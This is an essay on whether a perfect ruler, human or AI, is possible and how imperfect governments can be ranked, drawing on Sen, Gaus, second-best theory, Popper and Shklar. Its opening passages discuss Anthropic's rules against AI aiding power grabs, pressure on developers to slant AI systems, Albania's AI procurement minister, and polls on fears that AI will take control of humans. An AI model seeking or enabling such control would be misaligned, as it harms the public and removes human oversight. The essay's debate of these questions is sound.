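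Anthropic tells its AI, Claude, to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. This instruction is in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The reasoning resembles Alexander's argument about soldiers. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove that check unless it too refuses. In judging legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, is accountable to courts or elections, and is acting openly. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems power that people could not take back.

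These are sensible rules, and a system that followed them would be hard to use in a coup. But to follow them, Claude has to decide which governments and actions are legitimate, using criteria that Anthropic wrote. A company that wanted to seize power could write different criteria for its next model.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how hard it is to say who should have this influence. According to Reason, Anthropic would not sign a contract unless the department promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The department labelled the company a "supply chain threat", and Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained that the company wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Both sides had a point. Nobody elected Anthropic, and democracies normally reserve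 the power to veto military decisions for elected officials. But AI systems that obey the government in everything will also obey a government that spies on its opponents.

Outsiders would try to influence the developers too. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *AI #191*, warns that whenever AI systems take charge of something important, powerful people will press the companies that make those systems to slant them. The more an AI ruler could do, the more outsiders would gain by bribing, threatening or infiltrating the company that maintained it, even though corruption within the government would be rarer.

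In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. A machine can't take a bribe, but Diella had no independent authority. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for how the system worked, and a state agency had built it. By December the head of that agency and her deputy were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The accusation concerned the officials and not any decision of Diella's, so it isn't evidence that the system was corrupt. But the case shows that an incorruptible minister can guarantee little when other people build it, supply its information and carry out its decisions.

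### What the public thinks

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten of 2,140 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, Boston 25 News reported. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed. We can't tell from this how many would still object to AI government if somebody proved it safe, since some may want human control now because nobody has proved that.

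Many people, though far from all, fear losing control to AI. In an early 2026 Fox News poll of 1,004 voters, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 47% were not very or not at all concerned. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which The Pulse of NH covered in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. People could lose that ability even under a fully democratic government, if they got used to asking a chatbot how to vote.

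The public doesn't have much faith in the human alternative either. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure AI is used appropriately. In a later poll, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, and even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Alexander is also more worried about human misuse when he argues for AI soldiers that no human can command. But very few people in the later poll wanted to stop AI altogether, which is Mowshowitz's alternative to handover.

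Some people who insist on human control of AI probably also believe that it is at least as capable as their leaders. The Gazeta.Ru column reports a YouGov survey in which 67% of Americans rated AI as at least as good as Donald Trump in intelligence and competence. The figure for Barack Obama was 55%. These results deserve caution because the survey was light-hearted, the account is second-hand, and the figures include people who saw no difference. But if 67% of Americans rate AI at least as highly as Trump and about 80% want it kept under human control, at least 47% must hold both views. They would be drawing Estlund's distinction between knowing best and being entitled to rule, unless they simply doubt that a clever machine would be on their side.

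## If no ruler can be perfect, how can better and worse government be told apart?

Someone who gives up on finding a perfect ruler, human or artificial, might conclude that one government is as good as another, and that nobody can say Seretse Khama governed Botswana better than Raoul Cédras governed Haiti.

Some governments can be worse than others even if none is perfect. A policy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none, and it is worse than that alternative even if no policy is optimal. Few real governments are strictly dominated, since even a tyrant usually does something well, such as building good roads. But a ruler who starves half the country to pay for the roads is better than one who doesn't only if roads matter far more than lives, and people who disagree about liberty and equality can agree that they don't.

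### Comparing two mountains

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) argues that knowing what a perfectly just society would be like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real ones. He points out that being told the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. In an earlier lecture with the same title, Sen (2008) says that nobody needs to know Everest is the highest mountain to find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

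Knowing the ideal isn't enough to rank imperfect societies, because we also need a way to measure how far each one is from it. One society may fall short in liberty and another in how it shares out wealth, and we can't necessarily learn from a description of the perfect society which shortfall is worse. The option that most resembles the ideal also may not be the next best. For example, a person who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

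Sen is criticising a line of philosophers from Hobbes to Rawls who ask what a perfectly just society would be and say little about the differences between unjust ones. In the lecture, he compares the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance, with an imaginary United States that had insured them all but kept its other faults. Neither country is perfectly just, but he thinks a theory of justice should let us tell them apart. Likewise, eighteenth-century campaigners against slavery could know that abolition would be an improvement without ending every other injustice, or even describing how to end them.

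Sen's method leaves some questions open. In his best-known example, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks each child has a serious and impartial argument, and that there may be no right answer. Still, none of the three arguments supports giving the flute to a passer-by who wants it for firewood.

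People can also agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. Sen lists four objections to the 2003 invasion of Iraq: it lacked international agreement, the invaders were badly informed about Iraq's weapons, the American public had been misled, and the results were likely to be bad. Critics who accepted all four could call the invasion a mistake without deciding which objection mattered most.

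*On Sen on comparative justice* objects that if values are as plural as Sen says, justice is only one of them. A full comparison of two governments would also have to include others, such as prosperity, and would probably have more gaps. People could then rank fewer governments, but they could still rank some.

### Stuck on the lower peak

A. John Simmons, who gave the example of the just conquerors, defended the study of ideals in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*. *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens 2017) explains Simmons's reply to Sen. Simmons, like Rawls, thinks reform should aim to reach a just society eventually as well as improve the present one. An improvement now can make that goal harder to reach, just as a climber who only walks uphill may end up on a foothill and have to come down to reach the summit. For instance, a government that helps people buy private health insurance improves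 the present system but may create an industry rich enough to block a better public one later.

Simmons can accept that we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and McKinley without referring to Everest. He argues that the better of two next steps may not be on the better route.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus examined this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Replying to critics, Gaus (2018) gives an example in which a society has to organise four things: public goods such as roads, private goods, incomes and jobs. Markets, officials or voters can decide each of them, which makes 81 possible societies. (With ten things to organise there would be 59,049.) At present, officials decide about public goods and markets do the rest. A certain kind of socialist would leave private goods to the market and put everything else to a vote. She arranges five societies by how similar she thinks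 they are and scores each for justice:

```
Justice
  100 |                                        E
      |
      |
   60 |    A
   50 |             B
   40 |                      C
      |
      +----A--------B--------C--------D--------E----
                  today               ?      ideal
```

Society B is the one we have today. In Society A, officials also set incomes, which makes the distribution fairer but gives power to an expert elite, moving society away from the socialist's ideal of self-government. In Society C, voters decide about public goods, which is a step towards that ideal, but the rich may control the votes, and the justice score falls to 40. The socialist must choose between a better society now and one closer to her ideal, a dilemma Gaus calls "The Choice".

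The landscape can have more than one peak because institutions affect one another. If they didn't, a society could improve each of them separately, and the landscape would have a single peak, like Mount Fuji. Sen's advice to keep climbing would then lead to the top. At the other extreme, changing one institution might alter the effects of all the rest so much that a society's score would be no guide to its neighbours' scores. With ten yes-or-no choices, there would be 1,024 possible societies, each with ten neighbours that differ from it in one choice. Each society would have a one-in-eleven chance of scoring higher than all its neighbours, so there would be about 93 peaks on average, only one of them the highest. Real societies are presumably somewhere in between. Gaus cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules making up real institutions depend heavily on one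 another, so that changing one can have very different results in different settings.

Societies very different from one's own are also hard to judge. People can predict fairly well how a society much like their own would work, but the socialist can't score D, in which voters decide about public goods and officials set incomes. Gaus asks how she can then be so sure about E, which is even less like her own society. He thinks she would almost certainly change her mind about the ideal if her society ever reached D.

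Niskanen Center's *political idealism leads us astray* rejects as guesswork ideals like the stateless society that once guided its author. It describes pursuing them as a bet that uncertain benefits will one day make up for clear and immediate losses. Suppose the socialist's country can either stay at A, with a score of 60, for the next 90 years, or spend 30 years at 40 and then either reach the ideal or remain at 40 for the other 60 years. If we can add up scores over time, the second course is better only if the chance of success is above 50%. The people who live through the first 30 years may also not be the ones who benefit. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) mentions sacrifices of this kind in arguing that even practical theories of justice need some account of the ideal. Such an account would help people judge what a sacrifice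 was for, but not how much one generation may impose on another.

The choice may be less stark than the drawing suggests. A and D differ only in who decides about public goods, so the country could take the improvement at A and then move to D without passing through C. In practice, this depends on whether the officials at A would let voters take over some of their work.

A deeper problem, as Wiens points out, is that Gaus's model makes the strong assumption that each society has a numerical score for justice, shown as its height on the map. If some societies cannot be compared for justice, a map of real politics would have to leave parts blank, though it could still show where justice drops sharply.

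### When copying the ideal makes things worse

An economic optimum has to satisfy several conditions. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem showing that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of them, it is in general no longer desirable to meet the others, even when it can. Moving toward perfection one condition at a time therefore does not necessarily improve the economy. The best attainable result is called the "second best".

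Suppose a chemical costs £20 a tonne to make, and making it does £40 of damage per tonne to a river. If the price is £*p*, customers buy 100 − *p* tonnes. The full cost is £60 a tonne, so the country should produce the 40 tonnes that customers value at £60 or more. Two conditions for the optimum are that producers compete and that they pay for the damage they do. The table shows the output, and the value to customers minus all the costs, when the country meets both conditions, one or neither:

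| | Producers don't pay for damage | Producers pay for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 tonnes, £800 | 20 tonnes, £600 |
| Competition | 80 tonnes, £0 | 40 tonnes, £800 |

The monopolist restricts output to keep the price up and happens to produce exactly the right amount. If the government breaks up the monopoly but can't charge for the damage to the river, output doubles and the damage cancels the entire benefit. If it charges for the damage but leaves the monopoly alone, output is too low.

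The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* overstates the theorem when it says that an economy can reach the second best only by departing from all the other conditions. If the broken condition doesn't affect the others, it is still right to meet them. For example, a monopoly in chemicals is no reason to tolerate one in bread, unless the two markets affect each other.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether the theorem proves that getting as close as possible to an unreachable ideal is a mistake. In the example, the answer depends on what "close" means. A country with a monopoly and free pollution meets neither condition, yet it produces exactly as much as the ideal one. So the number of the ideal's features a country has copied is a poor measure of how well it is doing.

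Economists disagree about how useful the theorem is. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses it as a blackboard exercise that can't help with real public issues, and it indeed doesn't identify which second-best policy a government should choose. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem matters even for abstract political principles, not just for the policies that implement them.

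The theorem bears on perfect rulers. A perfect ruler would not need courts that can overrule it or elections that can remove it, and might govern better without the delays they cause. An ordinary ruler who abolished such courts and elections would be more like the perfect one but would probably govern much worse. Plato made the same point in the *Statesman* about officials who break the law without an expert's knowledge.

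### Getting rid of bad rulers

If people can't identify the best government, they might do better to guard against the worst. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, took this approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought Plato had misled political philosophy by asking who should rule, since the question invites answers like "the wisest" or "the best". Popper believed that rulers had rarely been above average, so it was sensible to prepare for bad ones. He proposed asking instead how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He later rephrased this as how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

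Popper called a government a democracy if the people could remove it without bloodshed, and a tyranny if they could not. He preferred even a bad policy in a democracy to the rule of a wise and benevolent tyrant, as long as people could work for peaceful change. This standard ranks governments by how easily a country can recover from a bad one, so nobody needs to know the best policy to apply it.

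Judging governments by whether voters can remove them counts against some admired democracies. In 1988 Popper argued against proportional representation because a party that has lost votes can often stay in office by finding new coalition partners. A government that expects to lose office may also neglect the future or enrich itself, like the Russian governors who became more corrupt as their terms ran out.

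Popper's question also leaves open who may remove a government. In 1948 South Africa's voters, nearly all of them white, peacefully replaced their government with one that introduced apartheid. They could have voted the new government out, but most of the people who suffered under it had no vote.

The American political theorist Judith Shklar offered a standard that condemns apartheid more directly. As a child she had fled Latvia with her family to escape both Hitler and Stalin. In "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989), she argued that politics should start from the greatest evil instead of the highest good. She thought that evil was cruelty, by which she mainly meant the strong deliberately hurting the weak to get something they want. Since governments have the most power to do this, preventing official cruelty and the fear it causes should come first. The South African police who beat black people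 to enforce the pass laws failed this test, whatever white voters thought of them.

But much bad government isn't cruel in Shklar's sense. An official who never opens the reports of a failed harvest may let thousands starve without meaning to hurt anyone. Sen would count this as an injustice, because somebody could have prevented the famine and didn't try. Shklar never claimed that cruelty was the only evil. A government that avoided it completely could still be lazy and incompetent, and people would need other standards to judge those failings.

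### Whose standards are these?

Both standards favour some values over others. Popper puts the chance of peaceful correction ahead of good policy, while Hobbes, who feared civil war above all, would put order ahead of both. Shklar recognised that putting cruelty first meant breaking with a religious tradition in which the worst sins are offences against God. An inquisitor who tortures a heretic to save him from hell may believe he is being kind. Shklar has to say he is wrong, which means relying on values he rejects.

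Gaus has a similar problem. He prefers the Open Society, where people with very different ideas of justice live together under shared rules. Wiens replies that the Open Society resembles the ideals Gaus wanted to dismiss and might dominate reformers' decisions in the same way.

Still, a standard can have wide support without being neutral. As with the four objections to the Iraq war, people can accept these standards for different reasons. A Catholic and an atheist may both want a ruler they can remove, because the next ruler might persecute either of them. Even if values depend entirely on attitudes, hardly anyone wants to be tortured, and more information or reflection is unlikely to change that. The argument is weaker for people who are certain their own side will always hold power. They may have no selfish reason to protect anyone else, and only values such as fairness could persuade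 them.

These standards also require less agreement than pursuing an ideal does. They exclude some governments and leave people free to argue about the rest, so socialists and libertarians can both accept them and still oppose each other in elections.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Popper's approach is weakest on the decisions that make people want a perfect ruler, because a society can learn only from mistakes it survives. Voters can remove a government that has ruined the economy, and a later one can repair it, but removing a government that has started a nuclear war won't bring back the cities. Institutions designed for correction may also act too slowly. Countries signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, and the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half.

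Dividing authority helps more when the danger is in acting than when it is in failing to act. In October 1962, while American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine near Cuba, its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts he needed two other officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Suppose that each of three officers, judging independently, makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If all three must agree, they will wrongly fire in only one of every 1,000 crises on average. But when they should act, for example by evacuating a city, at least one will wrongly refuse about 27% of the time. No voting rule eliminates both risks, so a society has to decide which mistake it fears more in each kind of case.

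Governments are not always slow to act together, either. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed on a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible in 1987. The remedy was far cheaper than giving up fossil fuels, which suggests that the climate treaty's failure had as much to do with conflicting interests as with slow procedures. A single world ruler could have overridden those interests, but whether that would have been an improvement depends on what else the ruler overrode.

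Some societies have tried to get quick decisions without permanent one-man rule. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator to deal with a particular emergency, for no more than six months. This worked for about three centuries. Sulla then revived the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar was made dictator for life. A time limit protects people only if somebody can enforce it, and an army strong enough to save the state may also be strong enough to ignore the limit.

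Some decisions can't be delayed, divided or reversed. If an asteroid were approaching and a risky attempt to deflect it had to begin tomorrow, the power to dismiss the ruler next year would help very little. Popper's standard is hardly useful here, and what matters is who is most likely to choose well. An exceptionally wise ruler would be most valuable in such a case. But the alternative to a slow parliament is whichever fast ruler is available, rather than a perfect one, and a ruler with poor judgement could make the disaster certain before anyone had time to object.

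Appointing a ruler whom nobody can remove is a decision that nobody can undo. According to the objection, the people and institutions that would make it can't be trusted with such decisions.
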